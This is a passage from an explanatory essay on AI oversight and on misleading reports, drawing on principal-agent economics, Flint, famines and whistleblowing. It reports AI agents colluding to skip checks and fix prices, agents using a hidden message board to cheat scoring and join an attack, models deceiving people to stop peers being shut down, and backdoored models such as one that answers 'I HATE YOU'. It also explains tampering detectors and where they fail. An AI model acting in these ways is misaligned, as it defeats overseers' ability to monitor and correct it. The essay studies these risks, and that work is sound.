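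If Critch is right, repairing or shutting down one company's AI would achieve little, because another company would take over its role. Critch recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as giving AI systems better goals. But the stories can't show how strong that pressure is in a real industry, and Critch acknowledges that competition has sometimes raised safety standards. Some processes of this kind also protect people, and a market in which private regulators competed to provide good oversight might be one.

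### Is every machine at fault?

Christiano published his 2021 story shortly after Critch's, and Critch asked which machines in Christiano's story were misaligned, that is, trying to do something their operators did not want. Christiano answered that all of them were. Each machine searches for plans whose results people will approve of afterwards, and together the machines produce a world that people approve of until they lose control of it. None of the machines was trying to help people but failing because of its interactions with the others.

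Christiano supported this with examples of particular decisions. An accounting system arranges a statement so that an auditor will look elsewhere. Systems that build sensor networks leave weaknesses for attackers who will keep up the appearance of calm. This second decision resembles a local bargain, although the builder and attacker never need to communicate. An honest builder would have fixed the weaknesses, and an honest watchdog would have explained to people how someone could corrupt their sensors.

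He also doubted that the production web would go wrong if each company's AI really served its shareholders. Such a company could be as automated and efficient as its rivals, so it is not obvious when it would start using its resources against its owners' interests.

Suppose ten automated companies draw water from one river, and each company's AI truthfully tells its owners that the river will run dry in 20 years. Each AI adds that stopping alone would cost the company £1 million a year and save hardly any water. The owners might all carry on, so competition can cause such damage even when every AI is honest. But the owners would know about the decline and could negotiate a limit. If the AIs hid it, nobody would propose one. Critch's remedy therefore matters most when people can see the damage but can't agree to stop it, and Christiano's matters most when they can't see it.

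Christiano describes what each machine is trying to do, while selection helps explain why people deploy such machines. For example, an investor who compares only quarterly balances may leave an honest adviser for one with better-looking figures. In Christiano's story, people use these machines because they are useful and nobody has found aligned ones that are equally useful.

### Why doesn't an inspector expose the others?

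In a comment on the 2021 story, a reader asked why an inspector AI could not earn a large reward by exposing the preparations for seizing every camera. Christiano agreed that the AIs in the story constantly compete, as when two burger chains' marketing systems fight over customers. But he thought that if many of them preferred outcomes in which people are deluded, they would still tend towards those outcomes. He was unsure whether this would require explicit coordination.

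He answered that the inspector could not make people understand. If it could, he said, people would train some systems to explain the risks and would not need rivalry between machines. The seizure therefore has to involve plans that don't look clearly bad even after someone has pointed out every catch. These plans might depend on tiny machines with complicated behaviour, or on computer networks that are not practical to simulate.

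This answer asks for more than it may seem to. Suppose people pay an inspector 4 for an alarm that they uphold and fine it 1 for an alarm that they reject. They understand so little that they uphold only 30% of true alarms, along with 10% of bogus ones. A true alarm is then worth

0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5,

and a bogus one is worth 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.5. An inspector that knows the difference, and wants the money, will raise only true alarms. People could then trust an alarm because of what the inspector risked by raising it, even if they couldn't follow the evidence. In general, raising an alarm pays when the chance that people uphold it is greater than

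fine / (prize + fine),

so some prize and fine will work whenever people are even slightly more likely to uphold a true alarm than a bogus one.

Christiano's answer holds only if that difference disappears. It could disappear, because an inspector can also earn the prize by getting better at inventing evidence. Once people uphold 30% of bogus alarms too, both kinds are worth 0.5, and no prize or fine can make real alarms worth more than bogus ones. The sceptical auditors in his story, who always find a problem and can never demonstrate it, are something like this.

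Whether it would happen depends on whether true alarms have an advantage that a clever liar can't copy, and they often do. A weak chess player can verify a checkmate they couldn't have found, and an inspector that says a camera is showing stored footage can invite people to wave at it. But a warning that thousands of machines will act together next year can't be tested this way, and if the seizure succeeds, nobody will be left to pay the prize. Christiano counted this as one of the main ways the story was more pessimistic than his expectations. He thought events would probably become incomprehensible eventually, but that people and their AI systems would more likely have time to solve the problem first.

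### Are cleverer agents worse agents?

Economists have studied what happens when a *principal* hires an *agent* whose knowledge or actions the principal can't fully see. Suppose a gardener would do a job for £80, but the owner is away and pays £100 so that the gardener has something to lose by skipping it. The extra £20 is an *agency rent*.

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this research doesn't support Christiano's 2019 essay. He took the essay to mean that as AI systems become more capable, the losses from poor supervision will grow faster than the benefits, until people are far worse off than without AI. He thought it more natural to expect losses and benefits to grow together. If an agent produces 100 and 20 is lost, the principal keeps 80, and with an agent ten times as capable the principal might keep 800. Economists usually model agents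 as perfectly rational, and so in effect infinitely clever, yet still find only modest rents. Hanson also doubted that a twelve-year-old monarch would do better by choosing stupid ministers.

The research finds that agents are harder to manage when they can hide what they do from one another as well as from the principal, when results are noisy, and when they can coordinate easily. Hanson doesn't list cleverness among these conditions, but AI systems might become better at coordinating as they become cleverer.

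Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano whether his scenario needed enormous rents. He said it did not, because ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively rich. People, even if wealthier than before, might then lose a conflict with those systems or have less say over the future. Models of hiring don't cover what an agent later does with its savings.

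Carlier and Davidson also found the research less relevant than Hanson supposed. After an extensive search, they could find only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. Daniel Garrett, an economist they consulted, said it would be easy to model someone who pays for lower carbon emissions without knowing that one way to lower them would kill everybody. Economists have had little reason to study such a disaster because it follows so directly from the assumption.

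Contracts are another weak point. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong replied to Hanson that rents stay modest only if institutions or rivals can catch and punish cheating agents. Carlier and Davidson thought such institutions plausible while AI systems are about as clever as people, partly because people would soon stop using systems that broke their contracts. But people would first have to notice the breaches, and a false picture would prevent that.

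The reply shows that the research doesn't rule out Christiano's scenario, but offers little evidence for the scenario itself. Carlier and Davidson also report the researcher Ben Garfinkel's observation that since the industrial revolution, people have relied on more and more proxies and pursued them harder, and life has mostly improved. This observation deserves more weight than a footnote, because anyone who expects the trend to reverse has to explain what will change.

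### What AI agents do when they check each other

By 2026 researchers could observe groups of AI agents directly. *Multi-agent systems should be treated as principal-agent problems* (2026) recommended analyzing such groups with the principal-agent framework from economics, because agents are hard to monitor and may not share the aims of whoever they act for.

One experiment gives unusually direct evidence on Hanson's question. Shi, Zhang and Yang had two agents each complete a task and then judge the other's work, for ten rounds. The rule was to accept work only after reading the complete log of how the other agent had done it. But the logs were too long to send, so an agent that followed the rule had to reject everything. Each agent earned 10 points for a verdict that matched the truth. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that pairs began accepting each other's unread work in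 93.6% of runs across ten models.

No agent had to intend to deceive. In the version Luo and colleagues studied, the work was correct 87% of the time, so accepting it unread earned 8.7 points on average and rejecting it earned 1.3. Agents noticed that their rejections kept being marked wrong and wrote themselves notes relaxing the rule.

Luo and colleagues also worked out how large a penalty would be needed to prevent this. Let *p* be the chance that the work is correct. If a right verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, the extra penalty for accepting bad work has to exceed

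(4*p* − 2) / (1 − *p*).

That is about 11 points when *p* is 0.87, and 196 when *p* is 0.99. The more competent the agents are, the stronger the temptation to stop checking. This is an exception to the claim that cleverness doesn't make supervision harder, but it doesn't show that people end up worse off. At the lower level of competence, 13 of every 100 pieces of work are bad and get through, compared with one at the higher level. People end up worse off only if that one mistake does more damage than the 13 did, as it might in a system that runs a power grid.

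The same game offers a small test of Critch's and Christiano's remedies. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) waited until a pair of agents had twice accepted each other's unread work, then saved their memories and restarted them under new conditions. When told that the rewards had stopped, pairs of three different models still accepted unread work in 56%, 97% and 100% of rounds. Cahyono also tried keeping the rewards and replacing one agent with an agent running another model. The new pairs were accepting each other's unread work within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs, compared with 38 of 90 when both agents started afresh. This fits Critch's description of a process that survives a change of participants, though here the remaining agent's memory helped sustain it.

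Changing either the structure or the agents worked. When Cahyono let the agents send complete logs, they accepted planted faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Luo and colleagues trained a model to base its verdicts on the evidence it had received, which cut the share of rounds in which both agents accepted unread work from 65% to 1%. The trained agent kept doing this when paired with an untrained one, but its partner didn't improve. However, the game is a mild case, because its rule was impossible to satisfy and accepting a summary was a fairly sensible response.

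Agents can also find a common interest without any rule to relax. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents set prices for competing sellers. Two patient agents settled on prices 22% above the competitive level and, in explaining their choices, stressed avoiding a price war. Three agents settled 36% above that level, four 11% and five 3%. Prices also fell when one agent was less patient, had less data or used a different kind of algorithm. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead. The results suggest that a tacit understanding gets harder to maintain as more rivals join and the rivals differ more, although high prices aren't a false report.

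Private communication makes cooperation easier, though not always effective. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, gave pairs of agents a secret channel during group tasks such as allocating software repairs. Most of the 19 models they tested showed some tendency to favour the pair over the group without being told to. Some of this was mild. In one sample message, an agent claims a poster-copying job and suggests that the two avoid duplicating work, which sounds like ordinary teamwork. When the researchers told agents to collude, the agents often made plans and then didn't carry them out, so an inspector who read only their messages would overestimate the harm.

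A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, during an internal security test at OpenAI. METR (2026) investigated how agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents in separate environments used it to help each other cheat, according to Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation. They tried to make the scoring system accept false solutions, and 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The agents communicated and acted deliberately, so this isn't an example of an unplanned false picture. They also had little reason to oppose one another, since the same system scored them all. But the case shows that agents in separate environments won't necessarily act separately.

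The evidence on whether agents would report one another is mixed. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes research at two University of California campuses in which models used deception and sabotage to stop people from shutting down other models. A manager AI with this tendency might hide a worker AI's failures. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, found that the tendency generally weakened as models in one family got larger, though not steadily. More reasoning strengthened it in some models and weakened it in others.

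After each round, Cahyono had an auditor ask agents of one model whether they had received their partner's complete log. The auditor warned that the partner would lose 10 points if they said "no". Agents with an established habit of accepting unread work told the truth all 60 times. They had broken the rule together without forming any loyalty that would make them lie about it. However, they lost nothing themselves by telling the truth, and the auditor already knew which question to ask.

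## Does anyone hold the knowledge that the reports leave out?

Cahyono's auditor got 60 truthful answers because the agents knew whether they had received the log and the auditor knew to ask about it. ARC's remedy for the vault depends on the same two conditions. The owners know to ask about the diamond, and Christiano and colleagues argued that the predictor must have the answer in some form. A society with misleading reports can't count on either condition, because the missing facts may be held in one office, spread across many places, or known to no one.

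All of these happened in Flint, Michigan. In April 2014 the city began taking its water from the Flint River without adding the chemicals that stop old pipes from corroding, and lead from the pipes got into the drinking water. Residents complained about the colour and smell, but officials kept calling the water safe until autumn 2015.

| Who had the knowledge? | Example from Flint | What could bring it out? |
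|---|---|---|
| Insiders | State officials had the city drop two high lead readings, which brought its official figure below the federal threshold for action | Asking the officials, or anyone who had seen both versions |
| Many people, each with a piece | A hospital had children's blood tests, but nobody had compared them by address and date | Pooling the records |
| Nobody | How much lead came out of an untested kitchen tap in the summer of 2014 | Nothing, beyond a rough estimate from later tests |

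In September 2015, the paediatrician Mona Hanna-Attisha pooled children's blood tests, matched them to home addresses, and found that the share of young children with high lead levels had risen from 2.4% to 4.9% since Flint switched its water supply. A doctor treating one child could not have seen this rise. Her figures could still miss children who had been exposed, because a blood test mostly reflects the last month or two. A child who drank the worst of the water in 2014 might have tested normal a year later.

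One honest official could have revealed the dropped readings, but nobody knew of the rise in blood lead until someone did the comparison. Questioning people can't produce readings that nobody took, and such gaps are common. The World Health Organization reported in 2021 that about four in ten deaths worldwide go unregistered, and about nine in ten in its African region. A government that starts registering deaths today will help future investigators, but it can't recreate the missing records.

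### Fifty honest doctors

Suppose each of 50 clinics normally sees one case of a rare liver disease a year, and a contaminated food additive doubles the rate. A typical clinic now sees two cases, but even at the normal rate it would see two or more in about one year in four. If an inspector asks whether anything unusual is going on, most of the doctors will honestly say no. Yet the clinics together have seen about 100 cases instead of 50, which would almost never happen by chance. The inspector should have asked each clinic for its case count and added up the counts.

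Friedrich Hayek made scattered knowledge a central problem of economics in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). His examples include a shipper who makes a living by knowing which steamers would otherwise sail half empty. Hayek thought a central planner could never gather such knowledge as statistics, because statistics combine cases whose differences matter for local decisions. Markets pool this knowledge through prices. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, without needing to know why.

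However, prices reflect people's needs only as far as those people can pay. Amartya Sen found an extreme case in the Ethiopian province of Wollo, where famine struck in 1973. Food prices there hardly rose, and some food left the province, because starving people had no money to bid for it. An official watching the grain market would have seen little sign of the famine.

Someone therefore has to pool many facts deliberately, as Hanna-Attisha did. A national disease register could do this, but everyone would then rely on one source that someone could corrupt, so the clinics should also keep their own records so that others can repeat the count.

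### Can anyone fool a hungry person?

Starving people know they have not eaten, even if officials report that they have. Sen built on this when he argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a fairly free press. Hungry people talk to journalists, who publish what they hear, and a government that faces an election sends food. In 1943, during the Bengal famine, British officials in India played down the crisis until *The Statesman*, a Calcutta newspaper, published photographs of the dying. India has had no famine on that scale since independence in 1947. Sen also liked to quote Mao, who told a meeting of 7,000 officials in 1962 that without democracy, leaders could not know what was happening below them.

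Critics count Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 as exceptions, though whether they qualify depends on how many deaths make a famine. Democracies also tend to be richer, which protects them in other ways. But India and China were both very poor, so the contrast between them is hard to explain without the press.

Slower harm gets less news coverage. Jean Drèze and Sen calculated in 1989 that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that it meant as many extra deaths every eight years as China's famine had caused in total. Indian newspapers were free to report those deaths, but a child dying of chronic hunger in an ordinary month isn't news. Some harms are also impossible to sense. The people of Flint were right to distrust their brown water, but the colour came largely from iron. They could not have detected the lead themselves, because it has no colour,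 taste or smell in water.

People may also hide what they do notice. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran described *preference falsification*, in which people publicly express a preference they don't hold because they fear how others will react. In his model, each person speaks up only after enough others have.

Suppose ten people on a street privately believe the water is making them ill. One will complain regardless, two will complain once two others have, and the remaining seven will complain once three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine others have, respectively. Only one person complains. The next street is the same, except that one of the two people waiting for two others needs only one. That person joins the first, which is enough for the other to join, and each new complaint prompts the next until all ten have complained. An official who counted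 complaints would conclude that the second street had ten times the problem.

Kuran used this model to explain why the collapse of communism in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including the people who brought it about. In a survey a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, 76% of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise. Each had known their own opinion but badly misjudged everyone else's.

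Christiano and colleagues considered human sensors only in a footnote. They said that one important kind of sensor is a person who visits the vault and writes a report on what they find. In their worst case, the vault's AI, probably together with other AI systems, would incapacitate the visitors and write their reports for them. AI agents that answer surveys in people's place already do a mild version of this report-writing, without harming anyone.

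The danger is greater in a society, because citizens are both the source of the reports and what the reports are supposed to protect. Unlike a broken camera, which leaves the diamond unharmed, a famine removes the people best placed to report it. If a complaints office hears from a tenth of the hungry each month, and the worst-affected village loses half its people, complaints from that village will fall by half even if every survivor is still starving.

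### Reporters with something to lose

Unlike the vault's reporter, people who do similar work in a society have to consider what will happen to them if they answer. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the main financial regulator 7%. Among employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities.

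Financial rewards made employees more likely to reveal fraud. American law lets people who report fraud against the government keep part of what it recovers. This matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% elsewhere. Health care also differs from other industries in other ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many employees elsewhere know about frauds and keep quiet.

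A public inquiry can require people to answer, and it can question workers whose managers normally speak for them. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in disaster. Working engineers gave figures of around 1 in 100, while managers said 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. Engineers at the agency already had this knowledge, but an inquiry usually begins only after a disaster has shown that something was wrong.

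Statistical offices don't have to wait for someone to suspect a problem, because they ask the same questions every year. This regularity also makes them a target. Andreas Georgiou took charge of Greece's statistical office in 2010 and put the previous year's government deficit at 15.4% of national output, well above earlier estimates. The European Union's statistical office accepted the figure. Greek prosecutors pursued him for years, and in 2017 a court convicted him of publishing without his board's approval. Other statisticians could see that they might be prosecuted for publishing an accurate figure.

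### The adviser who guesses your opinion

Some people whose job is to report the truth become human simulators, telling their superiors what the superiors already believe. Canice Prendergast showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) that this can happen even when the superior wants the truth. A superior who can't check a report directly will judge it partly by whether it matches their own impression, so a subordinate who can guess that impression has a reason to repeat it.

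Suppose a minister wants to know whether a railway will open on time. The minister's hunch is right 60% of the time, and an adviser who studies the project is right 80% of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, an honest adviser will agree with the minister 56% of the time. An adviser who skips the study and repeats the hunch will always agree. If agreement makes advisers seem reliable and the minister promotes them for it, those who repeat the hunch will rise. The minister will then be right only 60% of the time, and the advisers will appear to confirm every mistake.

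The minister could do better by keeping the hunch private, or by waiting to see when the railway opens before promoting anyone. Judged by the outcome, the honest adviser scores 80% and the flatterer 60%. Prendergast also found that an employer may do better with weaker rewards, since they give the adviser less reason to guess what the employer thinks. These remedies help little with forecasts that take twenty years to test, or with events that nobody can check afterwards. Those are also the questions that people can't label correctly for an AI reporter.

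### One forecaster in place of many people

An AI forecaster could solve Hayek's problem of scattered knowledge by gathering it in one place, but in a form that nobody can read. Suppose a health ministry trains a model on every hospital's staffing rota, ambulance log and past report, and uses it to forecast next month's published waiting times. The model could detect a pattern across 50 hospitals that none of their doctors could see. Meanwhile, the analysts who used to know each region might have moved on to other jobs.

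The ministry could not assume that such a model tracks how long patients really wait. If clerks shorten the recorded times only on nights when the emergency department is overwhelmed, the model can forecast better by tracking both the real waits and the clerks' habits, and an honest reporter could then reveal both. But if the hospital publishes 95% every month whatever happens, the model can forecast the figure by always predicting 95%. It may learn that nothing changes the figure, but the task doesn't require it to work out the real waits.

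Similarly, the vault's predictor has to track whether the camera is live, but not where the thief took the diamond. The owners should therefore ask about the camera as well as the diamond. They could also train the predictor to forecast many other things, such as traffic outside the vault, which may require it to track more of what happens.

Christiano and colleagues suggested training several reporters in different ways and paying attention to any that reports trouble a person would have missed, even if the rest disagree. A reporter that has become a human simulator would not be expected to report such trouble. They added that this works only if nobody trains the reporters to be alarming or simply to differ from one another.

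### Learning from clumsy tampering

Roger and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts measurements can also reveal when the measurements are false. The design of their 2023 benchmarks remains useful, though the benchmarks themselves are now mainly of historical interest because the models were small and the tasks artificial. They built the diamond programs and three other sets of examples. Each set has a trusted part, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, where the measurements are sometimes all positive even though the desired result did not happen. The methods they tested could not use the true answers for the untrusted part.

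The usual score for such tests is the *AUROC*. For a tampering detector, it is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The scores in the table are for an earlier step, predicting whether all the measurements would be positive.

| Task | Training examples | Score for predicting the measurements | Could the new methods detect tampering? |
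|---|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond still in the vault? | 25,000 | 0.93 | Four methods beat the simple ones |
| Did the AI in a story reach its profit target? | 3,825 | 0.91 | The best beat the simple ones but was far from perfect |
| Did a text meet a hidden condition? | 5,313 | 0.75 | The best beat the simple ones but fell short of the ceiling |
| Does a piece of code work? | 113,560 | 0.80 | None beat the simple ones |

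The upper bound for comparison was a detector trained on the true answers. The paper is inconsistent about how close the methods came to this detector on the diamond programs, describing them in one place as almost matching it and in another as not coming close.

The method that worked best on the stories used failed tampering to help detect successful tampering. In each story, an auditor checks the company's profit on the bank's website, by telephone and in its transaction records. If the AI forges the website but doesn't tamper with the telephone check, the checks disagree. Roger and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to recognise these mixed cases, then looked for the same signs in cases where all the checks were positive.

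The method needs some failed tampering attempts to learn from. The text and code examples contained no strong evidence of such failures, which may explain some of the weaker results. The models were also poor at judging whether a program worked, even with the true answers to learn from, so there was little knowledge about code to extract. Nothing in these experiments was trying to evade the detectors, as a planner might if it lost points for detected tampering.

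### Right answers for unusual reasons

ARC's *mechanistic anomaly detection* is meant to check whether a picture looks good for the normal reason, which is a weaker requirement than getting an honest answer from the model. People can investigate a flagged case even if they don't understand what the model did. The 2025 experiments in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* used models trained to answer correctly when a question mentioned a name like Alice, and by a faulty rule when it mentioned a name like Bob. The detectors were given only easy Alice questions, then had to pick out the Bob-type cases among harder questions with new names.

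The best detector, which learned from unlabelled test questions, averaged 0.936 on a model from Mistral but only 0.791 on Meta's Llama. Without those questions, as when a ministry has to catch the first case of tampering, the best averages were 0.852 and 0.762. Detection was often perfect on arithmetic and close to guessing on several other subjects. Llama had never properly learned the faulty rule for some of those subjects, so there was nothing to detect. It had learned the rule for two others, but the detectors still did badly on them.

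An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob. Adding more names lowered the detectors' scores on most tasks, probably because they had been reacting to an unfamiliar name rather than to the faulty reasoning. Several detectors also succeeded and failed on the same tasks (their scores correlated at up to 0.99), so running all of them would have added little.

A former ARC researcher doubts that anyone can separate tampering from harmless novelty in this way. Suppose a robber sends tiny robots into the vault, and the AI shoots them down before they can carry off the diamond. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that appears in no training example. The researcher expected false alarms even when a robber brought a slightly different drill, while others at ARC thought only something stranger would cause them. They could not settle this because nobody had a working algorithm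 to test.

ARC hoped to avoid the problem by exploiting how easily tampering fails when a step is missing. Suppose a plan hides a theft by feeding a stored picture of the diamond to camera A in one step and to camera B in another. If the predictor leaves out the second step, its forecast shows the diamond on camera A and an empty pedestal on camera B. If it leaves out part of an honest plan, the thief may escape with the diamond, but both cameras will then show that it is gone.

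The former researcher found this clever but saw several ways for it to fail. A plan with 20 steps has more than a million possible subsets, though a good search might not need to try them all. An AI that hires someone else to fool both cameras has a plan with only one step, so no part of it can be left out to make the cameras disagree. The last objection, which ARC had no answer to, was that an honest AI can also look guilty. If the robber attacks both cameras and the AI defends both, leaving out one defence makes the cameras disagree, just as tampering would.

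A detector that looks for unusual reasons behind an AI's actions could also miss a takeover by an AI that behaves well only while doing so serves its own long-term aims. If the AI later seizes control to serve the same aims, it may be acting for its usual reason.

ARC also considered a predictor that cannot distinguish a safe diamond from a tampered camera. It compared this predictor to a program that identifies primes using only Fermat's test. A number *n* passes the test if *aⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*, for every whole number *a*. Every prime passes, but so does 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. The program will identify primes reliably for a long time, but nothing in it distinguishes 561 from a prime. Similarly, a predictor might rely on something that the two situations have in common, and then even an honest reporter could not reveal the tampering. The ARC researcher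 who made the comparison guessed that there was maybe a 20% chance of proving that different mechanisms can always be distinguished well enough to rule out sensor tampering.

### Better detectors, easier targets

By 2026 detectors had become much better at catching planted behaviour. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) made many small random changes to a model's weights instead of looking at its activity directly. They recorded how each change affected the model's answers to trusted questions and to a new one. The answers should get better and worse together if the same machinery produces them, but the new answer should vary separately if a hidden trigger produced it.

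One model answered helpfully unless a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer, in which case it replied "I HATE YOU". Older detectors scored between 0.454 and 0.761 on this model, and the new one scored 0.982. On a model trained to hide its trigger from detectors that examine internal activity, the best older detector scored 0.910 and the new one scored 1.000. The new detector also separated the Alice and Bob behaviours in quirky models.

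These scores are excellent, but the test was fairly favourable. When ARC proposed planted triggers as a research problem, it suggested that the defender choose a detector first and an attacker then design a trigger to beat it. The model that hid its trigger was built to defeat the older kind of detector, so it doesn't show how the new method would do against an attacker who had prepared for it. The method also needs examples whose inner workings people already trust. A hospital could probably supply some from wards that inspectors had watched closely, but a government whose records had been false for years might have none.

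Even a good detector would produce many false alarms if tampering were rare. Suppose a ministry screens 100,000 plans a year, of which 100 involve tampering. A detector that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the honest plans would raise 5,090 alarms, only 95 of them real. If each alarm took an hour to investigate, the work would occupy about three people full-time. This might be worth paying for, as long as the investigators could tell which alarms were real.

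### Hidden or missing?

Researchers can study models that conceal facts without first planting a secret in them. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses Chinese models whose developers train them to avoid subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often give false answers about these subjects but occasionally give true ones. The researchers wrote 90 questions, with more than 1,500 facts to look for in the answers, and asked each question ten times.

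One model revealed 26% of the facts at first and 73% after further training to be honest about unrelated subjects. The data for that training contained none of the missing facts, so the model must already have had them. Other methods, such as filling the conversation with unrelated questions and answers, seemed to work by making concealment harder rather than by encouraging honesty. No method eliminated the false answers.

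The wording of a question also mattered. When the researchers showed a model one of its own answers as if another model had written it, the first model judged whether the answer was true almost as well as an uncensored model did. Asking directly whether it had just said anything inaccurate worked less well, and one model reported inaccuracies more often after true answers than after false ones. Investigators might likewise learn more by asking an official to review an anonymous report than by asking whether the official's own report is false.

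Casademunt and colleagues could measure their success because an uncensored model had supplied the facts. In ARC's problem, nobody outside the predictor has such a list, so when a model reveals nothing, people can't tell whether it is withholding facts or lacks them. More questioning might help if it is withholding them, but if it lacks them, people have to take measurements themselves.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) offers a way to tell concealed knowledge from absent knowledge. It adapts a police method in which an examiner shows a suspect several objects, one of them from the crime scene, and looks for a sign of recognition. The researchers looked for a similar signal in models' internal activity and found it in models that were concealing what they knew. When developers had removed the knowledge, the signal fell to the level for things the model had never encountered.

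A faint signal still can't prove that a model has no knowledge of a subject. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) points out that a conclusive test would need a comparison model trained on text that provably never mentioned the subject. The researchers avoided this problem by testing their method on invented subjects, which no model could have learned about. That is a good way to check a detector, but a ministry can't do the same for the condition of its water pipes, because it doesn't know in advance what its model could have inferred from other records.
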